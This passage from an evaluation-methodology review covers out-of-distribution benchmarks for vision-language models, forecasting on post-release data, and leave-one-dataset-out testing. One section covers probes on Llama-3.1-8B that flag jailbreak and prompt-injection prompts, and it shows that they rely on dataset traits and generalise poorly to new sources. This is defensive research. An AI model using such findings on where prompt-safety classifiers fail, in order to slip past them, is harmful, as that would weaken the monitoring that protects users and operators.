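where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The score is therefore low when the image makes the caption hardly more likely than it was anyway. Lin and colleagues expect this for objects that are marginal to a scene and for objects in an unusual form, such as a skateboard made of cake. But people seldom mention the books in the background of a living room, so "book" can score low for a perfectly ordinary photo. As with the alignment scores of Teterwak and colleagues, a low score doesn't establish that such images are new to the model.

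The final benchmark has about 40,000 questions, two for each pair, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?" A model that always answers yes scores 50%, while one that consistently fails to detect the book gets both questions wrong.

The ten tested models, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored between 85% and 93% on ID pairs and between 58% and 69% on OOD-H. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 65.1%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the source dataset, as Gemini's accuracy shows:

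| Source of the images | ID (%) | OOD-S (%) | OOD-H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.9 | 75.9 | 66.8 |
| LVIS | 87.7 | 51.6 | 35.2 |
| nuScenes | 90.4 | 77.3 | 57.0 |
| Cityscapes | 96.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 |

All ten models score below 50% on the OOD-H pairs from LVIS, so they must often have answered that objects were absent when annotators had marked them. The objects may be new to the models, but they may also be tiny or have debatable labels.

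Some of the errors also disappear when the question changes. Asking Gemini to break the information down step by step raised its OOD-H accuracy from 63.5% to 73.5%, so it could recognise at least some of the objects it had missed. The same request raised InternVL2's accuracy by a similar amount but lowered GPT-4o's.

### Labels made from other models' mistakes

Labelling data by model behaviour can produce this pattern without any shift. Suppose all the pairs come from the training distribution, but some are harder. Every model is right 95% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs and 50% of the time on the rest, and the models' errors are otherwise independent. Suppose we then group the pairs by how many of two models get them wrong. A third model will be right on 94% of the pairs that neither got wrong, 78% of those that one got wrong, and 54% of those that both got wrong. Accuracy falls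 in the same order as on ID, OOD-S and OOD-H, although the groups differ only in difficulty.

The problem could be worse if the tested models share components with the labelling models. Lin and colleagues list LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL with CLIP image encoders, so these two might miss whatever CLIP misses. Yet they lost 22 and 24 points between ID and OOD-H, less than the 32 lost by InternVL2, which has a different encoder. Lin and colleagues also relabelled the COCO images using two other models, GroupViT and LiT. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points for each of the four models they tested, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP specifically. But all four labelling models match images with text, so they may miss the same things.

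Lin and colleagues chose two of the benchmark's settings using results from the models it tests. They set the threshold at 0.05 because it gave the widest gap between OOD-S and OOD-H for Llama-3.2-Vision, at 7.4 points compared with less than 2 for stricter thresholds. They used two labelling models because most of the tested models scored lower with two than with one, three or four, and they took the lower scores as a sign that the labels matched what is OOD for these models. After this tuning, low accuracy on the benchmark is weak evidence that its data are OOD.

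Checking the models' training text avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues found 50 open models whose published lists of training data include COCO. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, so they applied the same labelling rule to COCO's training images and searched each model's training text for the flagged objects. For 49 of the 50 models, the flagged object appeared in the text in less than 5% of cases, allowing for sampling error. Only 27 models met a 2% limit.

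This is good evidence that the training text rarely mentions these objects, but the images were in the training data. The models were trained on the image of the living room with the book, though no caption mentioned the book. Only two of the ten tested models, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, are among the 50. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Lin and colleagues rely on behaviour alone, arguing that accuracy falls about as much as it does for the two InternVL models. Harder questions from the training distribution could cause the same drop.

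### Whether the OOD images are just hard

Lin and colleagues anticipate this objection and build a set of hard images for comparison. They ran an object detector, YOLOv8, on COCO and kept the boxes where it was least sure of its own predicted class. They then measured how many points of accuracy nine models lost on these pairs and on COCO's OOD-H pairs, compared with ID pairs:

| Model | Loss on hard pairs | Loss on OOD-H pairs |
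|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.7 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 30.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 11.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| InternVL2 | 7.7 | 27.7 |
| Gemini | 6.0 | 25.1 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.65, so models that lose more on the hard pairs tend to lose less on the OOD-H pairs. For comparison, Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of hard pairs, and the losses on every sample had a correlation above 0.9 with those on the full hard set. They conclude that the OOD pairs are fundamentally different from hard ones.

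The OOD-H pairs are clearly not the ones that are hard for this detector. Only 206 pairs are in both sets, which is 4.1% of the OOD-H pairs and 7.8% of the hard ones. The paper gives both percentages a hundred times too small. But the OOD-H pairs may still be hard in some other way. The 1,000 samples all come from one detector and one rule, so their losses would agree closely whatever that rule measured. A fairer comparison would use a second kind of difficulty, such as very small or half-hidden objects. If losses on those also correlated negatively with losses on the detector's set, the −0.65 would not be evidence of a distribution shift.

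The correlation is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.059 with nine models, and it is negative only because of InternVL2, GPT-4o and Gemini. For the other six models, the published accuracies give a weak positive correlation of about 0.26. The hard set may also contain wrong labels, because the published procedure uses the detector's predicted class, with no mention of checking it against COCO's annotations. Some pairs could name an object that isn't in the picture, and a model would lose points for correctly saying it is absent.

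Lin and colleagues also note that losses vary less between models on the OOD-H pairs than on the hard ones. They attribute this to a shift that affects every model, but the labelling rule is another possible cause. Most models will probably miss pairs that two models both miss, while the hard set reflects where a single detector was uncertain.

### Forecasting data from after the models' release

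A date is a simpler criterion than a model's response, and it guards against the common problem of published test sets ending up in training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* for four base language models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other test questions, with their reference answers, for 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval and 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA. Giving no credit for leaked questions moved it from first to last among the four models. Finding no leak with this method doesn't prove that the training data excluded the test set, but a model can't have memorised observations made after its release.

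In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) apply this criterion to time-series forecasting models. Every forecast starts on 1 January 2026, which they say is after all the pretrained models were released. The data come from public sources in five domains: Wikipedia pageviews, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates. Pageviews appear as daily, weekly and monthly series, so there are seven groups in total.

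The comparison covers thirteen forecasters. Six are pretrained on large collections of time series: three Chronos models from Amazon, two TimesFM models from Google and Moirai 2 from Salesforce. Three more (LightGBM, an LSTM and N-BEATS) are trained on each dataset separately. The other four are classical methods, including automatic ARIMA, Theta and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle.

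The main error measure is the mean absolute scaled error,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the forecast}}{\text{mean of } |y_t - y_{t-m}| \text{ over the earlier data}},$$

where m is the length of the cycle, for example 24 for hourly data. The denominator can ruin an average. One Danish hydropower series was almost always zero, and until Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded it, it gave two of the models an average MASE in the millions. They therefore base their main comparison on ranks.

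Pretrained models perform best in five of the seven groups. Theta ranks first on electricity, though several pretrained models are statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, the test detects no difference between the thirteen models.

### Periodicity, noise and familiarity

Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected some property of the series to explain where pretraining helps. They measured seasonal strength, which is high when a series repeats regularly, and spectral entropy, which is high when it is irregular. The fourth column below gives their comparison of the best pretrained model with the best classical one. The last column compares the best pretrained model with the best of all seven models without pretraining, based on their published errors.

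| Group | Seasonal strength | Spectral entropy | Error reduction against classical (%) | Error reduction against all seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pageviews, daily | 0.10 | 0.93 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Pageviews, weekly | 0.00 | 0.92 | 28.4 | 10.7 |
| Pageviews, monthly | 0.06 | 0.87 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Weather | 0.77 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Air quality | 0.34 | 0.84 | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| Electricity | 0.47 | 0.83 | −10.6 | −10.6 |
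| Exchange rates | 0.00 | 0.93 | not significant | not significant |

Neither property explains the gains. Weather is the most regular group but has only a middling gain, while pageviews have almost no measured seasonality and the largest gains. Exchange rates are as irregular as daily pageviews, yet pretraining brings them no clear benefit. Seven groups are also too few for a meaningful correlation.

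The pattern does match the training data of one model family, TimesFM. Google's researchers describe that data as mostly Wikipedia pageviews, with around 100 billion data points up to late 2023. The 2026 pageviews are new observations, but of the kind that made up most of these models' training data. The last column strengthens this pattern, since the gains on weather and air quality nearly vanish against models trained on the same data.

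Wikipedia traffic might suit all pretrained models, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ranked the six pretrained models against one another on every series. TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places ahead of Chronos models on pageviews and 0.09 places ahead on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so a series that is hard for every model doesn't affect the comparison. The difference between the two leads is statistically clear but small. If we pick one pageview series and one non-pageview series at random, TimesFM's lead is larger on the pageview series about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

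Familiarity with Wikipedia is a plausible cause, but the p-value (below 0.00001) overstates the evidence for it, because the test treats 2,254 series as independent although they come from only five domains. If familiarity made no difference, Wikipedia would still have a one in five chance of being the domain where TimesFM leads by most. TimesFM also leads on data other than pageviews. In the published ranks among all thirteen models, it is ahead of Chronos by 1.3 places on daily pageviews and 0.9 on weekly pageviews, but by only 0.3 on monthly pageviews, which is less than its lead on exchange rates (0.5) or air quality (0.4).

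Chronos-2 also achieves most of TimesFM's gain on Wikipedia. On weekly pageviews, its error is 26% lower than the best classical method's, compared with 28% lower for the best TimesFM model. On monthly pageviews, Chronos-2 has the lowest error. Either Chronos-2 was also trained on a lot of Wikipedia traffic, which the study doesn't establish, or most of the gain has another source. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the finding an association, not a demonstrated mechanism.

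### New dates and new domains

Even with these doubts, the study separates two meanings of "unseen". Pageviews from January 2026 are unseen by date, because no model released earlier can have been trained on them. But they are still a familiar kind of data to a model trained on years of pageviews, which has learned how interest in a page typically rises and fades. Similarly, a hospital that tests a forecaster on next month's admissions rules out memorised answers, but it still doesn't know whether a good score comes from general forecasting ability or from training on other hospitals' admissions.

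The distinction may not matter to that hospital, since the hospital benefits from a model that is familiar with admissions data. The distinction does matter when someone uses the score to predict performance on a different kind of series. Adding more public datasets may not help, because the easiest data to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to collect for pretraining. The data for all five domains in this study are public, so the models may have trained on several of them.

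If developers disclosed which kinds of data they used and how much of each, researchers could choose domains that one model had trained on and another had not. For each domain, they could check whether the model trained on it did better relative to the other model than it usually does. Under the sign test that Gupta and Sethi used for image datasets, six domains with differences all in the same direction would be enough for a significant result. With access to the data itself, researchers could run a stronger experiment by removing one domain, retraining the model and measuring how much performance drops, as others did by removing drawings from CLIP's training images. For vision-language models, they could also use the captions to check whether an overlooked object is rare in the images or only in their descriptions.

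Even if developers disclosed their training data, the boundaries between domains would still be unclear. Visits to an online shop resemble Wikipedia pageviews more than they resemble temperatures, so whether a kind of data is unseen is a matter of degree. A date cutoff is exact, but it stops working once newer models train on data from after that date. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore publish scripts that download current data instead of a fixed test file, which the next generation of models could train on.

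## Malicious-prompt classifiers and novelty detectors: holding out examples or whole datasets

Researchers often train a small classifier on top of a large model. Outsiders can't control the large model's pretraining data, but researchers choose the classifier's training data themselves. Usually they pool many public datasets, set aside some examples from each for testing and train on the rest. This tests whether the classifier works on new examples from the same sources, but not whether it has merely learned to recognise those sources. Every dataset has its own traits, such as formatting or image size, that appear in both the training and test examples. If these traits also predict the label, a classifier can pass the test by relying on them and still fail on data from other sources.

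Two studies from 2026 measured the problem by leaving out whole datasets. One looked at classifiers that flag malicious prompts, and the other looked at detectors that flag images unlike a network's training classes.

### How easily a network names a dataset

Torralba and Efros, whose criticism of image datasets led to VLCS, showed in 2011 that a simple classifier could often identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He repeated the experiment with three huge collections of web images. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

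Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 experts in the 2024 study averaged 45.4% at identifying which collection an image came from, while a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. They suspected that networks use something people overlook. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing every image to a common size leaves faint traces. To test whether networks use these traces, they gave three trained networks 1,000 artificial textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in the collection DataComp. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp. When the researchers shrank all the real images to a smaller common size before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

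Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three clusters by their DINOv2 features, without using the collections' names. They conclude that the collections differ little in content, because the clusters matched the collections for only 47% of images. But a linear classifier on the same features identified the collections with 66.9% accuracy. Clustering finds the largest differences between images, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, and these may not be the differences that separate the collections. The classifier's extra accuracy could come from content or from leftover resizing traces, either of which a classifier could use as a shortcut.

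### Eighteen prompt datasets and three protocols

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pools 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It merges two closely related datasets for the main results, leaving 17. Six are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign (such as ordinary instructions or office emails) and six are mixed.

The main classifier is a linear probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After the model processes a prompt, the probe takes the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the prompt is malicious. As in linear probing of image networks, the pretrained model doesn't change.

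Fomin measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three protocols gave these results:

- In five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on four fifths of the pooled prompts and the test uses the remaining fifth. AUROC was 0.996.
- Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which supply new prompts from sources already in the training data. AUROC was 0.997.
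- In leave-one-dataset-out testing, each of 17 probes trains on 16 datasets and the test uses the other one. AUROC was 0.912.

The last protocol applies DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out design to whole datasets. It lowered the score for other language models too, from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 for two small Qwen models.

Some of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. The 0.912 is based on the pooled outputs of 17 probes with different training data, and an output of 0.3 may not mean the same thing from one probe to another. The best threshold for an individual dataset ranges from 0.01 to 0.73. A probe could therefore rank the prompts within its own test dataset well and still lower the pooled AUROC. But poor ranking also contributes to the drop, since AUROC within single mixed datasets ranges from 0.655 to 0.994.

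Accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 shows how much the gap varies. These are the six datasets with official test sets:

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy, same source in training (%) | Accuracy, whole dataset left out (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
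| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy has a standard error of almost 4 points, and the true gap for deepset could be zero or close to ten points.

When each of the 17 datasets is left out of training in turn, accuracy on it ranges from 42.8% for HarmBench to 99.6% for Dolly. HarmBench contains only malicious prompts, so its figure is the share detected, while Dolly's is the share of benign prompts correctly left unflagged. Accuracy averages 73% on the six malicious datasets and 94% on the five benign ones. On BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are malicious, the probe is 63.1% accurate, whereas flagging every prompt would be 95% accurate.

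Detection rates can differ as much between datasets of the same kind as between datasets of different kinds. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain requests for harmful content, but the probe detects 90.8% of AdvBench and a different share of HarmBench. The detection rate also depends on the language model. On the InjecAgent dataset, it is 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

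### What the name of the dataset gives away

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a prompt's dataset nearly determines its label. Based on the published counts, always predicting the more common class in a prompt's dataset would give 90% accuracy. Ranking prompts by the share of malicious examples in their dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97. A cross-validated score of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that the probe has learned much about malicious prompts in general.

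The probe's input does contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier that Fomin trained on the same activations named the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large number of mostly inactive features. Always naming the largest dataset would be right for about 14% of prompts.

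But a probe doesn't have to use all the information available to it, and the evidence that dataset traits cause the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing is mixed. In datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, the source alone doesn't determine the label. Yet the gap averages 12.5 points across five of these datasets (excluding BIPIA). The probe must have learned something more specific there, such as how the malicious prompts in one collection differ in style from the benign prompts in the same collection.

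Fomin also looked for individual features whose importance depends on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for a feature's weight. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classes these as shortcuts. A threshold of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts, and 0.7 would give 28. However, a feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset can also have low retention, because it loses its weight when that dataset is left out. Removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

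Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy should have risen if the directions carried only misleading information. It rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Fomin concludes that the information about datasets partly overlaps with the information about malice. Some overlap is hard to avoid in this pool, since anything that separates malicious from benign prompts also helps tell the malicious datasets from the benign ones. Six other remedies, including adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the data, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. A pool in which every dataset contained both classes would make it easier to tell whether the remedies fail or the two kinds of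 information can't be separated.

Leaving out one dataset also doesn't fully separate the test prompts from the training data. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset. Those copies stay in training, so the test probably overstates the probe's accuracy on benign prompts, although Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leak. Similar datasets stay in training too. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

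### Other classifiers tested on new sources

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of prompt classifier on 694 prompts from three datasets. A fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.98 on new prompts from the same datasets and 0.87 on their main OOD test set. All the malicious prompts in that test set come from HarmBench, and all the benign ones come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A classifier can therefore score well even on new sources by telling two datasets apart, if their differences happen to resemble those in the training data.

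A new source is also not necessarily harder. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own sources, 0.67 on the main OOD set and 0.92 on another OOD set, where it also had the best macro F1 of all the models. Someone who tested only on that last set would have recommended the simplest method and reported no drop in performance from the change of source.

Testing on different sources can also change the class balance. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, a 2025 paper on prompt classifiers that need little compute, trains on four sources and tests on five others. Malicious prompts make up 97% of the test set from those five sources, compared with 55% in the paper's ordinary split, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would be 97% accurate.

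The pattern also appears outside language. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that stricter separation of training and test data lowered the scores of systems that detect attacks on computer networks. These systems also transferred poorly between two related traffic datasets, from 2017 and 2018, even when the attacks were similar.

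### Whole datasets declared novel

An image classifier always outputs one of its training classes, even for a picture that shows none of them. A novelty detector uses the classifier's internal activations to score how unfamiliar the picture is, so that a person or another system can handle the doubtful cases. Researchers call this task OOD detection. The detector only has to flag OOD images, whereas the models in the earlier benchmarks had to label them correctly.

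Researchers usually test a novelty detector by treating the classifier's training dataset as familiar and other datasets as novel. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, uses five novel datasets, including the species photographs of iNaturalist and a collection of textures. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it uses six, including MNIST.

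Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) object in *ICONIC-444* that the datasets most often used as novel data were made for other tasks. Some of the supposedly novel images contain known classes. One dataset has a category of hayfields, although ImageNet has a class for hay, and some pictures of the sky contain aeroplanes, another ImageNet class. Large pretraining collections can also include images similar to the supposedly novel ones.

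Their alternative contains 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small object, mostly food, from a single industrial sorting machine. A classifier learns some of the kinds, and others serve as novel examples. In one task, the classifier learns seven kinds of almond product and the detector has to flag 380 other kinds of food. All these images come from the same camera and have the same blue background, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the source. The benchmark still uses outside datasets for more extreme novelty.

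In a test assembled from separate datasets, each dataset is either entirely familiar or entirely novel, so a detector can classify every example correctly by identifying which dataset it came from. The same is true of prompt datasets that each contain only one class.

Researchers also use novel datasets to adjust their detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the same three researchers compared 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network. They presented the detectors as needing no novel images, but tuned the settings of some on a validation set that included such images. No detector was best in every case. Other researchers fit combinations of scores on novel images, then test those combinations on other images from the same dataset. Tuning a detector on images from the test dataset is a form of what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection.

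### Measuring the inflation

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from having seen the dataset on which it is tested. They split each novel dataset into two halves. For a target dataset t, they fitted the detector in two ways:

1. On familiar images and the first half of t. The detector's AUROC on the second half of t is w(t).
2. On the same familiar images and the first halves of all the other novel datasets. The AUROC on the second half of t is h(t).

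The inflation is the average difference over the set T of novel datasets,

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big).$$

Both scores use the same test images, so a dataset's difficulty can't by itself produce inflation. But besides having access to the target, the first fit can be tailored to one dataset, while the second has to work across several. A third fit, on all the datasets including the target, would show how much of the inflation comes from this tailoring, but Lee and Kang don't report one.

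They compare everything with a score that needs no novel images at all. For each image, they compute the squared distance $d_c$ between its features and the average features of every class c, and combine the distances as

$$S = \log \min_c d_c - \log \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c).$$

The score is high when the image is far from every class and about equally far from all of them. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100.

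| What the researchers fit | ImageNet, target seen | ImageNet, target unseen | CIFAR-100, target seen | CIFAR-100, target unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the target | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on 13 summary scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
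| Linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Neural network on all features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features looks almost perfect when the fitting data include part of the target dataset. It beats the unfitted score by 9.8 points in that case, but by 2.5 points when the target dataset is held out, so about a quarter of the gain remains. On CIFAR-100, holding out the target dataset turns a 13.7-point gain over the unfitted score into a 6.1-point loss.

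The difference is larger still when the user sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. The linear fit on all ImageNet features then wrongly accepts 5% of novel images when the target was seen and 35% when it was unseen. On CIFAR-100, these rates are 26% and 80%.

### Why one tuned constant shows no inflation

An older score is the smallest distance minus a constant times the variance of the distances. OpenOOD designates one novel dataset for choosing such constants. When Lee and Kang tuned the constant on that dataset, AUROC was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100. Tuning it on the other datasets gave 89.41% and 80.73%, so the choice of tuning dataset caused practically no inflation. They conclude that the common practice of tuning on the designated dataset is sound for a single constant, but that every larger fit fails.

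The designated dataset partly explains this result, because it is only one of the five test datasets for ImageNet and one of the six for CIFAR-100. For the other datasets, Lee and Kang did not tune the constant on the target in either condition, so little inflation was possible. When they tuned the same constant on each target in turn, the inflation was 0.52 and 1.53 points.

They report the designated-dataset condition only for the constant, so it isn't clear whether a larger fit would inflate the score much under the same rule or simply score badly. In another experiment, they fitted a linear detector to an image's distances from all the ImageNet classes, using one novel dataset, and tested it on a different one. It averaged 84.8%, well below the unfitted score's 89.1%. Fitting on two, three and four datasets raised the average to 87.9%, 89.3% and 90.1%. On CIFAR-100, the average rose from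 67.0% with one dataset to 76.1% with five, still below the unfitted 80.8%. More varied fitting data helped on both benchmarks, but neither has enough datasets to show where the improvement would stop.

### Hiding which class is near

Lee and Kang attribute most of the inflation to class identity, meaning information about which training class an image resembles. For example, if a novel dataset consists of flowers that ImageNet lacks, its images will lie closer to the ImageNet class "daisy" than to "truck". A detector with access to this information may learn to treat closeness to "daisy" as a sign of novelty, which helps it detect more flowers from the same dataset but not novel vehicles.

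For the control, the researchers compared two detectors with the same number of inputs and the same linear fitting rule. One received the distances to all classes in a fixed order, so the first distance was always to the same class. The other received the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each one belongs to.

| Input | ImageNet, inflation | ImageNet, target unseen (%) | CIFAR-100, inflation | CIFAR-100, target unseen (%) |
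|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances in class order | 8.33 | 90.11 | 16.83 | 76.12 |
| Distances sorted by size | 3.11 | 88.94 | 6.83 | 80.02 |

Sorting reduced the inflation for all 17 networks. The number of parameters mattered much less. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit on the 13 summary scores with larger and larger neural networks, going from 13 parameters to 540,000, inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points.

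Low inflation doesn't mean a detector is better, though. On ImageNet, using the distances in class order inflates accuracy more but still gives higher accuracy on unseen datasets. The information about classes is partly useful there. Someone choosing a detector should compare scores obtained with the target dataset unseen, and use inflation only to judge how far to trust a published figure.

A formula explains the pattern for linear detectors. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image of dataset t, in a feature space scaled by the spread of the data. A detector fitted on t points along $\Delta_t$, while one fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two directions, the loss in separation is

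$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

If the displacement has length 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation is 3 with the target seen and 1.5 with it unseen, giving AUROCs of 98.3% and 85.6%. If all novel datasets lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and there would be no inflation. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for those that reveal it. Over 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

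The formula doesn't distinguish between reasons why the directions differ. Digits and textures differ from photographs of animals in content, which a detector may fairly use. They can also differ in original size, and Lee and Kang resized all the novel images for CIFAR-100 to 32 pixels. The resizing traces that Saleknia and Sabokrou found could also contribute to the inflation, but the control with sorted distances doesn't test this.

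### Labels, difficulty and the number of sources

A left-out source may simply be harder, as in the wheat benchmark. Both studies check for this by also testing detectors that had access to the source.

Differences in labelling are harder to rule out, and as with the X-rays in the OODSelect study, they can look like reliance on a shortcut. One collection might label every prompt from a hacking contest malicious, including harmless first attempts, while another would label those attempts benign. A classifier can learn the contest collection's rule only if it trains on that data. Relabelling a sample from every dataset under one definition would show how much this matters, but Fomin uses the existing labels.

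*Beyond the Fold* (2026) describes the same difficulty in datasets of facial movements, where it also recommends leaving out whole datasets. Annotators marked one movement in 59% of one dataset and 1% of another, and some datasets have no labels for certain movements. The recordings also differ in whether people posed, reacted spontaneously or were in pain. A poor score on a left-out dataset could come from any of these differences.

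The small number of datasets also limits both studies. Like DomainBed's error bars, Fomin's 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC doesn't include the uncertainty about a new source. If the 17 datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the average accuracy of 80.6% across them would have a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 89%, and accuracy on a single new dataset could fall well outside it. Lee and Kang's result holds for all 17 networks, but the networks were tested on the same five or six novel datasets.

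Public datasets are also not a random sample of what a deployed system will meet. Fomin warns that holding out a dataset understates the problem when the remaining ones were built in a similar way, and that the test doesn't measure performance against attackers who adapt to the classifier. A company could add a more relevant source by labelling some of its own traffic and keeping it out of training. The benign share of that traffic is probably far above 53%, so the company would need the false-alarm rate on its own prompts more than another pooled AUROC.
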